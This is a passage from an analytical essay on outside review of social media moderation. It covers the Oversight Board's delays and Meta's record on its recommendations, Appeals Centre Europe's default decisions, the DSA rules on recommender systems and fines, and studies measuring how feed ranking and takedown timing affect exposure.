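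Demotion also comes up in cases about other issues. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board is fine with leaving manipulated content on Facebook* describes a manipulated protest video that Meta's automated systems flagged as potential misinformation and showed to fewer people outside the United States. They also queued the video for fact-checkers, who had too many posts to reach it. About 100,000 people saw it anyway. The Board agreed that the video should stay up and said it should have had a "High-Risk" label. The video therefore lost viewers because of an automated flag that no one ever confirmed. The flag was correct, but an accurate video could have lost viewers in the same way.

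### Appeals against demotion in the EU

Since March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe has accepted disputes about posts and accounts that a platform has restricted, for example by demoting them or adding a warning screen. Someone in the EU whose post Meta has put behind a "Mark as Sensitive" screen may therefore be able to appeal to an outside body, an option the Indian news organisation lacked.

The Appeals Centre began accepting these disputes in the last month its latest report covers, and the report gives no results for them. It accepts only disputes about restrictions from the last six months, so an author who slowly realises that her audience has shrunk may complain too late. The Appeals Centre also depends on the platform for evidence. It saw the content in only about a third of its decisions on removals, and to review a demotion it would also need to know whether the platform had applied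 a penalty, when, and under which rule.

Suppose a photographer's posts usually reach 2,000 people and now reach 300. If the platform gave her a statement of reasons, the Appeals Centre can compare it with the platform's policy and recommend lifting the restriction. If she received none, the platform may have broken Article 17, or people may have lost interest in her pictures. A default decision in her favour would not show which happened or what the platform should change. It could still prompt her to go to a regulator, which has the power to demand an answer.

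The gardener whose photo ranked below the jibe has no right to an outside review, because that right applies only to restrictions, and ordinary ranking does not count as one.

### The DSA's rules on recommender systems

For ordinary ranking, the DSA relies on disclosure, user choice and access to data. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. If a platform offers several ways to order a feed, it must let users switch between them easily.

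A user can learn from the list of parameters that replies matter more than likes. The list need not include the fact that a reply counts 27 times as much as a like, which decided the order in the example. It doesn't show what the system promotes in practice either, because that also depends on what people post and how they react.

Article 38 obliges the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling, the automated analysis of a person's behaviour and characteristics. A feed of recent posts from accounts the user follows would qualify. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta over Facebook and Instagram returning users to the profiled feed after they had opted out. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the opt-out last. The group did not have to show that Meta had mishandled any post, so the case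 dealt directly with the feed's design.

The opt-out gives readers more control but does little for authors. A photographer can't choose which feed her followers see her pictures in, and if only a few of them opt out, her audience will hardly change.

Article 40 lets the Commission and national regulators demand data and require a platform to explain the design, logic and testing of its algorithms. Researchers can apply to a national regulator for non-public data to study systemic risks in the EU or measures against them. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, be able to protect the data, disclose their funding and publish their results free of charge. They can also ask the platform directly for publicly accessible data.

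The detailed rules for non-public data took effect on 29 October 2025. Their preamble mentions data about recommendations and the results of platforms' own product experiments (A/B tests). These results may be the most useful records a platform has. If Twitter had tried a reply weight of 1 on a million users, its engineers could have seen how the change affected anger, time spent and the spread of news. An outsider would have to build an experiment to find out.

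### The Commission's investigations of recommender design

The European Commission can examine ranking without waiting for a disputed post, and has opened cases about ranking against TikTok, Meta and X.

In February 2026 the Commission took the preliminary view that TikTok's addictive design breached the DSA. It named infinite scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender system, and thought TikTok had not properly assessed the harm to users' wellbeing, including that of children. It suggested that TikTok might have to change the recommender system. TikTok can see the evidence and reply before any final decision. A separate case, opened in December 2024 after Romania's annulled presidential vote, concerns the risk that people could manipulate TikTok's recommendations during elections.

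The Commission opened two relevant cases against Meta in 2024. Part of the April case concerned whether Meta's policy of recommending less political content on Facebook and Instagram met the DSA's requirements on transparency and election risks. Individual authors could not easily have challenged that policy, because it applied to a whole subject and did not depend on anyone breaking a rule. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would start showing more political content again. The May case concerns children, including whether recommendations draw them into "rabbit holes" of ever more similar material.

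The European Commission has been investigating X's recommender system since December 2023. In January 2025 it ordered the company to hand over internal documents about the system and recent changes to it, and to preserve records of future changes. A year later it extended the investigation to cover X's switch to a recommender system based on Grok, the AI model of X's sister company xAI. The fine X received in December 2025 was for breaching other duties, including giving researchers access to data.

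These investigations examine ranking much more deeply than the Oversight Board can. The legal question is whether a platform assessed and reduced the risks, so the Commission doesn't have to decide how prominent any post should have been. But it does have to show that the ranking contributes to harm, which requires measurement.

### Measuring a feed from outside

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues compared two versions of the same person's feed. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that collected ten posts from each user's ranked feed and ten of the latest posts from accounts the user followed. Participants rated the posts without knowing which feed they came from.

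Among political posts, 62 per cent of those chosen by Twitter's software expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent in the chronological feed. Hostility towards the other political side appeared in 46 per cent of the chosen posts and 38 per cent of the chronological ones. Participants did not prefer the political posts the software chose. Because the study compared both feeds for each person, the difference can't simply reflect angry people following angry accounts. The comparison shows what the ranking promoted, but not whether this changed anyone's views.

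Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues tested whether changing the order of posts affects how people feel about the other party in *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (2025). During the 2024 US presidential campaign, 1,256 people used X for ten days with an extension that reordered their feeds. A large language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party. The extension moved these posts down for some participants and up for others, and the study included control groups. Seeing fewer of these posts made people feel about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them about two points colder. This is a small change for one person, but the paper compares it to roughly three years of change in these feelings in the United States.

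A larger experiment, *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (2026) by Germain Gauthier and colleagues, assigned almost 5,000 American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023, using the platform's own switch between the two. People who moved to the algorithmic feed used X more and shifted towards conservative positions on some political questions, such as the criminal investigations of Trump. Moving to the chronological feed had no comparable effect. One explanation is that the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following those accounts after switching it off. If so, switching to the unprofiled feed that Article 38 guarantees may not undo the effects of the profiled one.

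These results don't apply to every platform. In the partnership that Facebook had mentioned to the Board, Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) studied more than 40,000 Facebook and Instagram users for three months around the 2020 election. They moved some users to chronological feeds and left the rest with the algorithmic one. Those they moved spent less time on the platforms, but the researchers found no significant effect on polarisation. That fits Gauthier's finding that switching the algorithm off does little. Critics later pointed out that Facebook had temporarily changed its ordinary ranking during the study, so the comparison group was not seeing the usual feed.

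The studies needed very different amounts of help from the platforms:

| Study | What it needed from the platform | What makes routine repetition difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | A chronological feed, and no blocking of the extension | Recruiting users, and reaching people who use only the phone app |
| Piccardi and colleagues | No blocking of the extension | The same, plus ethical review of changing what people see |
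| Gauthier and colleagues | A switch between the two feeds | Paying thousands of people to keep to one setting for weeks |
| Guess and colleagues | Full cooperation, including control of users' feeds | The company can decline, or change its ranking during the study |

The first design would suit a regular audit best. Paying 800 volunteers €20 each per month would cost €192,000 a year for one platform, before salaries and software. The panel size and payment are assumptions, but even several times that amount would be small compared with the cost of individual appeals. An auditor could use the panel to see whether the share of angry posts rose after a change in the ranking, without needing to know the new weights.

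Such a panel would still depend on the platforms' tolerance. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who had used a browser extension to study political advertising, saying they had broken its rules on collecting data. Browser extensions also can't read phone apps, and most people use social media on their phones. Researchers can open test accounts and record what the app recommends, but a test account has no friends or history, so its feed may differ from anything a real user sees.

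## Whether review comes soon enough

When review is slow, a wrongly removed post loses its audience, and a harmful post that the platform left up keeps reaching people. In the meantime, the fault behind either decision can cause the same error in other posts.

### Deadlines and durations

Most of the deadlines below come from the Oversight Board's current bylaws. Meta (2025) now reports its progress on recommendations twice a year instead of quarterly, to give its staff more time to carry them out. The 65-day average is Appeals Centre Europe's own figure, and the DSA requires the yearly audit.

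| Step | Time | Counted from |
|---|---|---|
| User appeals to the Board | 15 days at most | Meta's final decision |
| Board chooses the case | Normally 90 days at most | The appeal or Meta's referral |
| Board issues a standard decision | 90 days, as a target | The announcement of the case |
| Board issues an expedited decision | 30 days at most | Acceptance of the case |
| Meta carries out a ruling | 7 days | The ruling |
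| Meta replies to recommendations | 60 days | Their publication |
| Meta reports its progress | Every six months | The previous report |
| Appeals Centre Europe decides a dispute | 65 days on average, ranging from two weeks to three months | The start of the dispute |
| Auditor checks compliance with the DSA | Every year | The previous audit |

If every stage of a standard case takes the full time, the ruling comes 195 days after Meta's final decision on the post, and Meta's reply to any recommendations comes 255 days after that decision. These totals exclude any gap between choosing a case and announcing it, and the time Meta needs to change its software.

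Facebook (2020) originally expected the Board to decide a case, and the company to act on it, in about 90 days altogether. The Oversight Board's *Rulebook for Case Reviews and Policy Guidance* (2024) still counted the 90 days from when an appeal arrived. Under the current bylaws, the count starts when the Board announces the case, so the Board can take twice as long and still meet its target.

### Videos from Cambodia, Brazil and Iran

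On 9 January 2023 Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, streamed a speech on Facebook in which he told opponents who accused his party of stealing votes to choose between the courts and a bat. Users reported the video. Meta concluded that it broke the rule against inciting violence but left it up as newsworthy. On 29 June, 171 days after the broadcast and after about 600,000 views, the Board ordered its removal and recommended suspending Hun Sen's accounts for six months. Meta had 60 days to reply to the recommendation, which allowed it to wait until after Cambodia's election on 23 July. It declined the suspension at the end of August.

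Six days before Hun Sen's speech, a Facebook user in Brazil posted a video of a general urging people to go to Congress and the Supreme Court, with text calling on them to storm the buildings. According to Engadget's *Oversight Board criticizes Meta for refusing to take down Brazilian pro-insurrection video*, seven moderators reviewed reports from four people on 3 and 4 January, and none found a violation. Rioters broke into the buildings on 8 January. Meta removed the video on 20 January, after the Board shortlisted the case, and the Board ruled in June.

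Five days passed between the post and the riot. The Board could in theory have issued an expedited ruling in that time. But Meta would have had to refer the case or agree to the faster procedure, and its moderators had seen nothing wrong with the post.

The Oversight Board's *Graphic Videos From Iran* concerns two Instagram videos of people killed or badly injured during the crackdown on protests in January 2026. One showed a hospital in Tehran on 8 January, and the other showed morgues in Mashhad after killings on 9 January. Users posted them in February, and Meta removed both. After the Board raised the cases, Meta accepted that the posts were meant to raise awareness and restored them for adults, behind a warning screen. The Board published its summary decision on 1 September, at least 185 days after users posted the videos. It did not say when Meta restored them, so the public can't tell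 how long they were unavailable.

The value of a late correction depends partly on what the post was for. The user who posted the morgue video wanted to help families find the bodies of their relatives, and a few weeks' delay could have made the video useless to them. The other user, a journalist, described the hospital video as evidence of atrocities, and evidence keeps its value for much longer.

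### How fast a post loses its audience

For most posts, the audience comes early. A simple model assumes that views halve at a constant rate, so that the share of lifetime views still to come after *t* days is

share remaining = 0.5^(t/h)

where *h* is the half-life in days. With a half-life of seven days, 0.16 per cent of the views remain after 65 days, the Appeals Centre's average. A post that would have had 100,000 views gets 160 of them after the decision. With a half-life of one day, practically none remain.

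Measured half-lives are often shorter than a day. *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content* (Schneider and Rizoiu, 2023) cites estimates of 24 minutes for Twitter, 105 minutes for Facebook, 20 hours for Instagram, 8.8 days for YouTube and 3.75 months for Pinterest. On the simple model, a YouTube video would have 0.6 per cent of its audience still to come after 65 days, while a Pinterest post would have about two-thirds. An appeal can therefore still help a Pinterest user a lot, but hardly any of the Appeals Centre's disputes concern Pinterest.

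These estimates depend on what the researchers count. In *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023) repeatedly recorded the view counts of about 5,000 tweets and found a median half-life of about 80 minutes, more than three times the other estimate for Twitter. *Half-life of Youtube News Videos* (2025) counted only the first 24 hours of views and found that a quarter of news videos got half of those views within four hours. *Toward Maximizing the Visibility of Content in Social Media Brand Pages* (2019) found that posts on Facebook pages typically received 97 per cent of their reactions in the first week.

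The simple model probably exaggerates the decline. With a half-life of 80 minutes, a post should get almost no new views after a day. But Pfeffer and colleagues found that about a third of tweets gained over 10 per cent more views in the following two days. A few posts also go viral months later. Even so, most users who win their posts back after 65 days have lost nearly all of the audience those posts would have had.

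Delay does less harm to suspended accounts than to posts. Someone who recovers an account after two months has missed two months of posting, but gets back their photographs, contacts and followers. Many of the Appeals Centre's disputes concern accounts, so its 65-day delay does less harm than one would expect from the half-life of a post.

### When harmful posts lead to more

A harmful post can also provoke others, which keep spreading after the first has faded. Schneider and Rizoiu modelled this with a self-exciting process, in which each post makes further posts more likely for a while. They define a harmful post's potential harm, *n*, as the average number of harmful posts it directly provokes. If *n* is 0.8, one post provokes an average of 0.8 others, which provoke 0.64 more, and so on. The total, counting the original, is 1/(1 − 0.8), or 5 posts.

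Removing a post after a delay cuts *n* to a smaller number, *m*, the posts it provoked before its removal. The model assumes that the platform also removes each of those posts after the same delay. The share of harm avoided is then

harm reduction = (n − m) / (1 − m)

Suppose the platform removes every post after exactly one half-life, so that *m* is half of *n*. If *n* is 0.8, this cuts the total from 5 posts to 1.67, or by 67 per cent. If *n* is 0.4, it cuts the total from 1.67 to 1.25, or by 25 per cent. Removal after the same delay prevents more harm when posts are more contagious, because each removed post would have started a longer chain.

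Schneider and Rizoiu fitted the model to tweets from the second half of 2022 with the hashtags #climatescam and #americafirst. For a typical #climatescam discussion, *n* was 0.75 and the half-life was about seven and a half minutes. Removal after 24 hours avoided 29 per cent of the harm. For #americafirst, *n* was 0.44 and the half-life was about 14 minutes, and removal after 24 hours avoided 13 per cent. A platform would have to act within 2.2 hours to avoid 20 per cent of the harm from #americafirst discussions.

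In the model, removal after a day still helps despite such short half-lives, because the curve falls steeply at first and then very slowly. A little under one-seventh of the direct responses to a #climatescam post are still to come after 24 hours. Putting 65 days into the same formulas gives reductions of about 13 and 6 per cent, but that extends the curve far beyond the 24 hours the study tested. It also assumes that somebody removes every harmful post the original provoked, while a dispute settlement body rules only on the disputed post.

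Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, simulated illegal posts spreading among about 10,000 accounts linked as they were on Twitter. Removing posts within an average of nine hours cut the amount of illegal content in users' feeds by at least 95 per cent. Removal after an average of one day cut views by about 60 per cent, and removal after an average of more than 46 days made almost no difference. The benefit of removal within a day is larger in this simulation than in Schneider and Rizoiu's model, so neither can give an exact figure for a real platform. But together they suggest that an appeal lasting two months does little to stop a harmful post from spreading.

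Platforms are often slow too. Truong and colleagues used the DSA Transparency Database to estimate how long content that platforms labelled as illegal stayed up in 2024. It stayed up for about 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook, 87 on Instagram and 286 on YouTube. These times are measured from publication, and platforms report a median response of under 24 hours once somebody notifies them, so most of the delay probably comes before anyone reports the post, when no appeal is possible.

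### A fault that ends before the correction

A late ruling can still protect future posts if it leads Meta to repair a fault. Suppose a fault causes *E* errors a day and would last *L* days if nobody intervened. If review leads to a correction after *d* days, then

errors prevented = E × (L − d)

or none if *d* is longer than *L*. With 1,000 errors a day, a life of 720 days and a correction after 300, review prevents 420,000 of 720,000 errors. If the company replaces the system after 180 days and the fault goes with it, there are only 180,000 errors, and review prevents none of them.

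A delay of 300 days is realistic. The bylaws allow 255 days before Meta has to reply to a recommendation. In the Brazilian breast cancer case, Meta reported that it had improved Instagram's software about nine months after it removed the post.

The table gives the share of a fault's errors that review prevents.

| Life of the fault | Corrected after 300 days | Corrected after 60 days | Corrected after 10 days |
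|---|---|---|---|
| 720 days | 58% | 92% | 99% |
| 365 days | 18% | 84% | 97% |
| 180 days | 0% | 67% | 94% |

These percentages don't depend on the number of errors a day, because if a fault causes ten times as many errors, a correction after the same delay prevents ten times as many. But if Meta replaces the faulty software four times as often, a correction after 300 days may prevent none. The leverage argument compares the number of rulings with the number of posts, but how quickly the system changes matters just as much.

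Replacing a classifier doesn't always remove its faults, however, because the new one can inherit them from old training data. Written rules also tend to outlast the models used to enforce them, though Meta's sweeping rule changes of January 2025 show that a company can replace rules quickly too. A slow reviewer therefore has more reason to look for a bad rule than for a weakness in one version of a classifier.

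### Meta's new enforcement systems

In its third-quarter 2025 results, Meta reported testing more advanced AI for enforcement. It had begun to deploy that AI by 19 March 2026. The interval was probably shorter than the 255 days that a standard case and Meta's reply can take.

The Board is therefore ruling on decisions that Meta might now make differently. Users posted the Iranian videos the month before Meta's announcement, and the Board published its decision more than five months after the announcement. Meta does not appear to have published a list of the rules the new systems already enforce. Outsiders can't tell whether the mistake came from software Meta has since retired, or whether the replacement would make the same mistake.

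Meta could answer that question with little effort by running each disputed post through its current system when the Board rules and publishing the result. One post can't establish an error rate, but the Board has decided enough cases to make a useful set of tests. If the current system still removed the Iranian videos, the ruling would apply to it too. If it left them up, the Board could focus on other faults.

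Because deployment is gradual, new faults can also appear at any time, and some will end before an outside body can review them. In late 2025, for example, a short-lived bug raised Meta's false positives. An appeal could restore a post the bug had removed, but no outside body could have ended the problem sooner.

### The errors before the elections of October 2026

Meta deactivated the "No Kings" Instagram account at about 1 pm Eastern time on Saturday 17 October 2026, while the organisers were posting pictures of demonstrations across the United States. Common Dreams' *Fears of Big Tech Censorship Grow After Meta Suspends No Kings* reports that the account returned after about two hours, but its administrators could not post for hours more. By then much of the day's protest was over.

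In Brazil, Meta's systems restricted advertising accounts linked to President Lula before the presidential runoff on 25 October. Meta said technical errors had deactivated some of his campaign's advertisements and denied favouring either candidate.

The Board addressed both incidents in a statement on 20 October, three days after the No Kings deactivation and five days before the runoff. It said Meta had applied its fraud rules too strictly to Lula's accounts and should have passed the matter to an internal team of specialists, according to Exame's *Comitê da Meta diz estar preocupado com 'falhas recorrentes' no controle* (2026). The National reported that the Board also said it was unclear why Meta's election work had not led to a "much quicker resolution" of the No Kings matter.

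The Board can evidently comment within days when it doesn't have to select a case, question Meta and draft a ruling. But this statement was not a decision and did not bind Meta. Lula's campaign also could not have appealed to the Board, because the bylaws postpone appeals about advertisements to an unspecified date.

In the statement, the Oversight Board also reminded Meta of its recommendation, made after the video of the Brazilian general, to develop a way to evaluate the company's election work and publish the results. More than three years later, with another Brazilian election under way, the Board complained that Meta still published only general counts, such as the number of accounts removed. IANS's *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors* adds that the Board feared wrongful removals before an election could discourage people from taking part.

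A Brazilian court moved faster on the substance. On 19 October it gave Meta 24 hours to prove it was treating the two candidates equally, according to The Korea Times. A 24-hour deadline would still have been far too slow for the No Kings account, which was offline for two hours on the day that mattered most.

### Faster options

The Oversight Board designed its expedited procedure to allow a decision to be published within 48 hours of accepting a case. In August 2024 Meta asked the Board for guidance on Venezuelan posts that wished death on *colectivos*, armed groups that support the government. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board separates death threats and 'aspirational statements' in Venezuela* reported that by early September, while the post-election crackdown was still going on, the Board had ruled that both disputed posts could stay up.

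Expedited review is less thorough, because the full Board does not vote and the panel can decide without a statement from the user. It also requires Meta's agreement, which Meta is least likely to give when its staff have not noticed a problem, as with the Brazilian general's video. Letting the Board expedite a few cases a year without Meta's consent would remove that obstacle.

Appeals Centre Europe makes 72 per cent of its decisions by default, after waiting 30 days for the platform to provide evidence. If it waited seven days instead, those decisions could come 23 days sooner, and its overall average would fall from 65 days to about 48. This would help people with suspended accounts more than people whose posts were removed, since a typical post has lost its audience well before day 48. A shorter limit could also lead to more default decisions if platforms needed the extra time to find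 the content.

While a case is pending, the bylaws leave any interim decision to Meta. Truong and colleagues suggest that platforms reduce the visibility of doubtful posts until someone has assessed them properly. This could limit harm, but a post with a half-life of 80 minutes would lose most of its audience if demoted for a day, even if the reviewer then cleared it. Temporarily restoring a removed post carries the opposite risk, that a harmful post could reach most of its audience before the review ends. Interim measures suit accounts better. A platform could, for example, let a suspended user download their photographs and contact their customers while a reviewer considers the ban.

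The Board already has something like an informal interim measure. Meta removed the Brazilian video when the Board shortlisted it, five months before the ruling, and restored the Iranian videos after the Board raised them. The Board could therefore help more users by sending Meta a larger batch of doubtful decisions each week, before choosing which to review in full, although this would correct only the mistakes Meta was willing to concede.

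An alarm triggered by repeated successful appeals can detect a fault in days. In the model, a correction after 10 days prevents 94 per cent of the errors, even if Meta replaces the system after 180 days. But someone has to act on the alarm, as the Colombian police cartoon case showed. The alarm also won't go off if reviewers make the same mistake as the software, because the appeals then fail.

It would not have protected the No Kings account either, because one deactivation doesn't produce a run of successful appeals. When an error can do its damage in two hours, the check has to come before the platform acts. Cross-check exists for this purpose, though it has also caused long delays. According to Jovem Pan's *Comitê da Meta aponta ‘falhas recorrentes’ na moderação de conteúdo eleitoral*, the Board said Meta could have used it to guarantee a human review before any decision that would seriously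 hinder participation in a major political event. Meta would have had to put the organisers on the cross-check list before the day of the protest.

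## Whether platforms have to act on what reviewers find

Only the platform can correct an error, however quickly a reviewer finds it. Critics of the Oversight Board think this limits outside review more than the number of posts does. Platformer argued on the Board's fifth anniversary that Meta had reserved the right to rewrite its policies, even against the Board's recommendations and often with little explanation. Meta also holds the data that reviewers need, and it funds the Board. If the critics are right, adding members to the Board would do little to increase its influence.

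Small requests can help test whether volume explains a platform's failure to act on what reviewers find. A company that makes hundreds of thousands of mistakes a day can plausibly say that it can't correct each one. That excuse doesn't work when a reviewer asks for one statistic, one list or a few files a day. If platforms don't meet those requests either, volume is unlikely to be the reason.

### What counts as implemented

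In December 2025 the Oversight Board wrote that Meta had implemented 75 per cent of the Board's more than 300 recommendations. Meta says it has committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80 per cent (about 261) of the 326 it had answered by the end of that year. The percentages are close, but Meta's includes recommendations it has only promised to implement or to look into.

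An appendix to Meta's report on the second half of 2025 gives the status of the recommendations the company was still reporting on. Some of its 89 entries combine several similar recommendations.

| Status | Transparency | Policy | Enforcement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 8 | 6 | 7 | 21 |
| In progress | 2 | 34 | 13 | 49 |
| Long term | 5 | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| No further updates | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

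Meta can mark a recommendation as "complete" when it has done part of what the Board asked and stopped working on the rest. In 2024 the Board asked Meta to give former CrowdTangle users access to its replacement research tool within three weeks of their application. To show that it had done this, Meta was to give the Board a list of those users with their waiting times, and at least 75 per cent of the waits had to be three weeks or less. Meta built a new application portal, declined to share the list on privacy grounds, and marked the recommendation as complete.

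For at least six of the eight completed transparency recommendations, Meta committed only to "implement in part". The Board set a test for four of those six, and Meta doesn't claim to have passed any of the tests. One required a survey in which at least 75 per cent of researchers said they could reasonably continue their work with the new tool. Meta pointed to its public log of improvements instead.

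Meta may list a recommendation as "in progress" before it has decided whether to do the work. After the British riots of summer 2024, the Board asked the company to compare Community Notes with professional fact-checking on speed, accuracy and volume. Meta lists this as in progress, but has so far committed only to assessing whether the comparison is feasible.

"Long term" suggests slower work, and "no further updates" means Meta has stopped reporting. If the 66 entries marked "in progress" or "long term" are all unfinished and all belong to the 261, Meta had finished at most 195 recommendations, or 60 per cent of the total. The Board's figure of 75 per cent would be around 240 recommendations. The Board may be counting partial work on recommendations that Meta still lists as open, or crediting Meta for things it says it was already doing.

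Evelyn Douek objected in 2024 that the Board tracked whether Meta carried out its recommendations and not whether users were better off. That objection would apply even if people agreed on what percentage Meta had carried out. A count gives a new page on Meta's website the same weight as a repaired classifier. The count also depends on how the Board divides up its advice. The opinion on cross-check alone contained 32 recommendations, about a tenth of the total.

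The Board can reply that it checks Meta's progress itself. Its data team tracks recommendations with its own method, asks Meta for proof and publishes its own assessment. In a few cases it has also counted posts before and after a change. Some recommendations have also led to changes that users can see. Since 2024 Meta has told people which policy their post supposedly broke. It now also tells them when a government asked for the removal, and names the government body unless the law forbids it.

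Meta can prove that it has made a change without proving that the change works. In June 2025 Meta confirmed that it had created a framework for evaluating its election work, as the Board had recommended. The framework has eight "pillars", including risk management and reducing misinformation. In its five-year review, the Board welcomed the framework but admitted that it had not yet seen Meta use it. In October 2026 the Board was still asking for public measures of how well the election work performed, according to Exame.

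### Evidence that platforms don't provide

In 2023 the Board reviewed Meta's removal of American posts from opposing sides of the abortion debate. Meta had treated them as threats, although none broke the rules. To find out whether these were isolated mistakes, the Board recommended that Meta regularly publish the data it uses to measure how accurately it enforces its Violence and Incitement policy. By December 2025 Meta had not provided the data.

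Meta already measures precision for separate groups of removals. Publishing a figure for one policy would take some work, especially if the samples are small and the company has to explain the uncertainty. But it wouldn't require reviewing millions more posts. The critics' explanation therefore fits this refusal better than the volume of decisions does.

The dispute settlement bodies have a legal basis that the Board lacks, but they have the same trouble getting evidence. In the year to March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe made 10,285 decisions. In 7,378 of them, or 72 per cent, the platform had not provided the content, so the user won by default. About 1,200 of these concerned removed posts and 1,100 concerned posts left up. Nearly all of the remaining roughly 5,000 concerned suspended accounts.

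Meta gave the Appeals Centre the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. The Centre began taking such disputes in June 2025, so Meta would have needed to find about 15 posts a day to supply the content in all of them, a small task for a company of its size.

Some of the obstacles may be practical. Platforms sometimes tell the Appeals Centre that they can't locate the content, and a post from an account closed months earlier could be hard to recover. But the Appeals Centre says users had supplied all the details that the platforms had agreed were enough to find it. In other cases, platforms sent only the short biography from the user's profile. Platforms have also raised legal objections. Some argued that Article 21 of the DSA doesn't cover bans for repeatedly sharing possible violations, and YouTube maintains that the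 DSA doesn't cover comments at all.

A user doesn't learn from a default decision whether the ban was justified, and the platform doesn't have to lift it. When the Appeals Centre saw the content behind a suspension, it agreed with the platform about two-thirds of the time. If losing by default had serious consequences, platforms would have a strong reason to send in the cases they expected to win. They don't do so, which suggests that a default decision has few consequences for them beyond the fee.

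The Appeals Centre also gets no consistent data on what happens after it rules. It has sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on hate speech disputes from the three campaign groups in Slovakia, Poland and Belgium. In about a third of these, it agreed with the platform, so there was nothing to carry out. Of the remaining 700 or so, it knows of only "a handful" that platforms carried out. Platforms rejected the others or didn't answer.

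Platforms have acted on some decisions in individual cases but not on others. TikTok restored a Romanian user's account after the Appeals Centre found that the disputed post wasn't hate speech. But by mid-April 2026 TikTok had not removed a manipulated news video about Russian missile attacks on Ukraine, although the Appeals Centre had found that the video broke TikTok's own rule on AI-generated content. After the Liverpool–Galatasaray match, the Appeals Centre decided 20 disputes about racist Instagram posts against Meta, but several of the posts stayed up.

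### Meta's rule changes of January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end professional fact-checking in the United States and loosen its rules on hateful speech, particularly about immigration and gender. The new rules, for example, let users call people mentally ill because of their sexual orientation. Meta also said its software would stop searching for less serious violations and wait for users to report them.

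The charter doesn't require Meta to consult the Board before changing a policy. Meta's announcement that it would revise its approach to fact-checking took the Board by surprise, according to Platformer, which also reported that Meta had sidelined its own policy staff and let lobbyists rewrite the guidelines. The Board welcomed the news in a statement that Platformer called "bizarrely upbeat".

The Board was more critical in a group of rulings on 23 April 2025. It said Meta had made the changes hastily and outside its normal procedure, without publishing any assessment of their effect on human rights. It asked the company to assess that effect and report on it every six months. It also overturned Meta's decisions to leave up three posts from the British riots, and in that case asked for the comparison of Community Notes with fact-checking.

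In the same group of rulings, a divided Board let Meta leave up two videos about transgender people in the United States. One showed a woman being confronted for using a women's bathroom, and the other showed a girl winning a race. Because the Board also judges posts by human rights standards, it could have ordered Meta to remove the videos, but it could not restore the old rule for everyone else.

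The critics' strongest evidence is that Meta changed how it treated an enormous number of posts through one decision and did not ask the Board to review it, though the Board could have done so in a single opinion.

Volume and technical difficulty do matter in other cases. Meta agreed with the Board about breast cancer images in 2020 and improved its software, yet it wrongly removed more of them four years later. A company that wants to follow a ruling may still fail to apply it to every post. The critics' argument explains why the Board can't get certain data or stop a policy change better than it explains errors that Meta has tried to fix.

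### The Board's funding

Because a trust funds the Board, Meta can't cut the Board's funding right after an unwelcome ruling. But the trust needs new money every few years, and Meta decides whether to provide it.

The Board said in its five-year review that its operations were funded up to 2027. In May 2026 its co-chair Paolo Carozza announced a "top-up" to keep it running through 2028. Carozza said in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that Meta had also promised to keep referring difficult cases, answering questions and responding publicly to recommendations.

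The announcement didn't give the amount. Quartz (2026) reported that Meta's previous commitment, made in 2024, was at least $30 million a year for three years. *Meta gives Oversight Board $13 million to keep it afloat through 2028* (techyes, 2026), a brief item relaying Platformer's reporting, puts the new funding at $13 million. It adds that Meta had already cut the Board's funding earlier in the year, reportedly planned further cuts in 2027 and 2028, and may still stop paying after that. If the second-hand figure is right, the new funding would cover about five months at the old minimum rate.

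Kate Klonick worries that Board members avoid offending Meta to keep their pay. This is hard to test because nobody can observe the criticism they decide not to make. As evidence, Platformer cites the Board's silence in 2025 about revelations that didn't come from its cases, including Meta's rules allowing chatbots to engage in "sensual" roleplay with children and its internal projections that it would earn $16 billion in 2024 from scams and ads for banned goods.

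The Board has since spoken more bluntly. In September 2026, four months after the top-up, it condemned Meta's deepfake rules as fundamentally inadequate, and in October it criticised the company's election work without waiting for a case. This is evidence against the idea that Meta's money keeps the Board quiet, though members might also speak more freely if they expected the money to run out anyway.

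### Fines and orders under the DSA

The European Commission doesn't depend on platforms for money or permission. It can order a platform to hand over data and documents, and it can inspect its premises. It can fine a platform up to 1 per cent of annual turnover for giving false or incomplete information, and up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover for breaking the DSA's main duties. TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content* puts the higher limit at more than €12 billion for Meta.

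By early December 2026 the Commission had preliminarily found breaches in 20 cases and fined three companies, according to *Soziale Medien* on the German regional news site inSüdthüringen.

| Company | Date | Fine | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | December 2025 | €120 million | Misleading verification badges, a poor public archive of advertisements, and barriers to researchers who wanted public data |
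| Temu | May 2026 | €200 million | An inadequate assessment of the risk of illegal products |
| AliExpress | July 2026 | €550 million | Failure to stop the sale of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal products |

X is the only social network of the three. The Commission objected to its blue tick because anyone could pay for a badge that users might take as proof of identity. The decision didn't cover wrongful removals or the ranking of posts. The part about researchers still matters for outside review because researchers need public data to check a platform's claims about itself.

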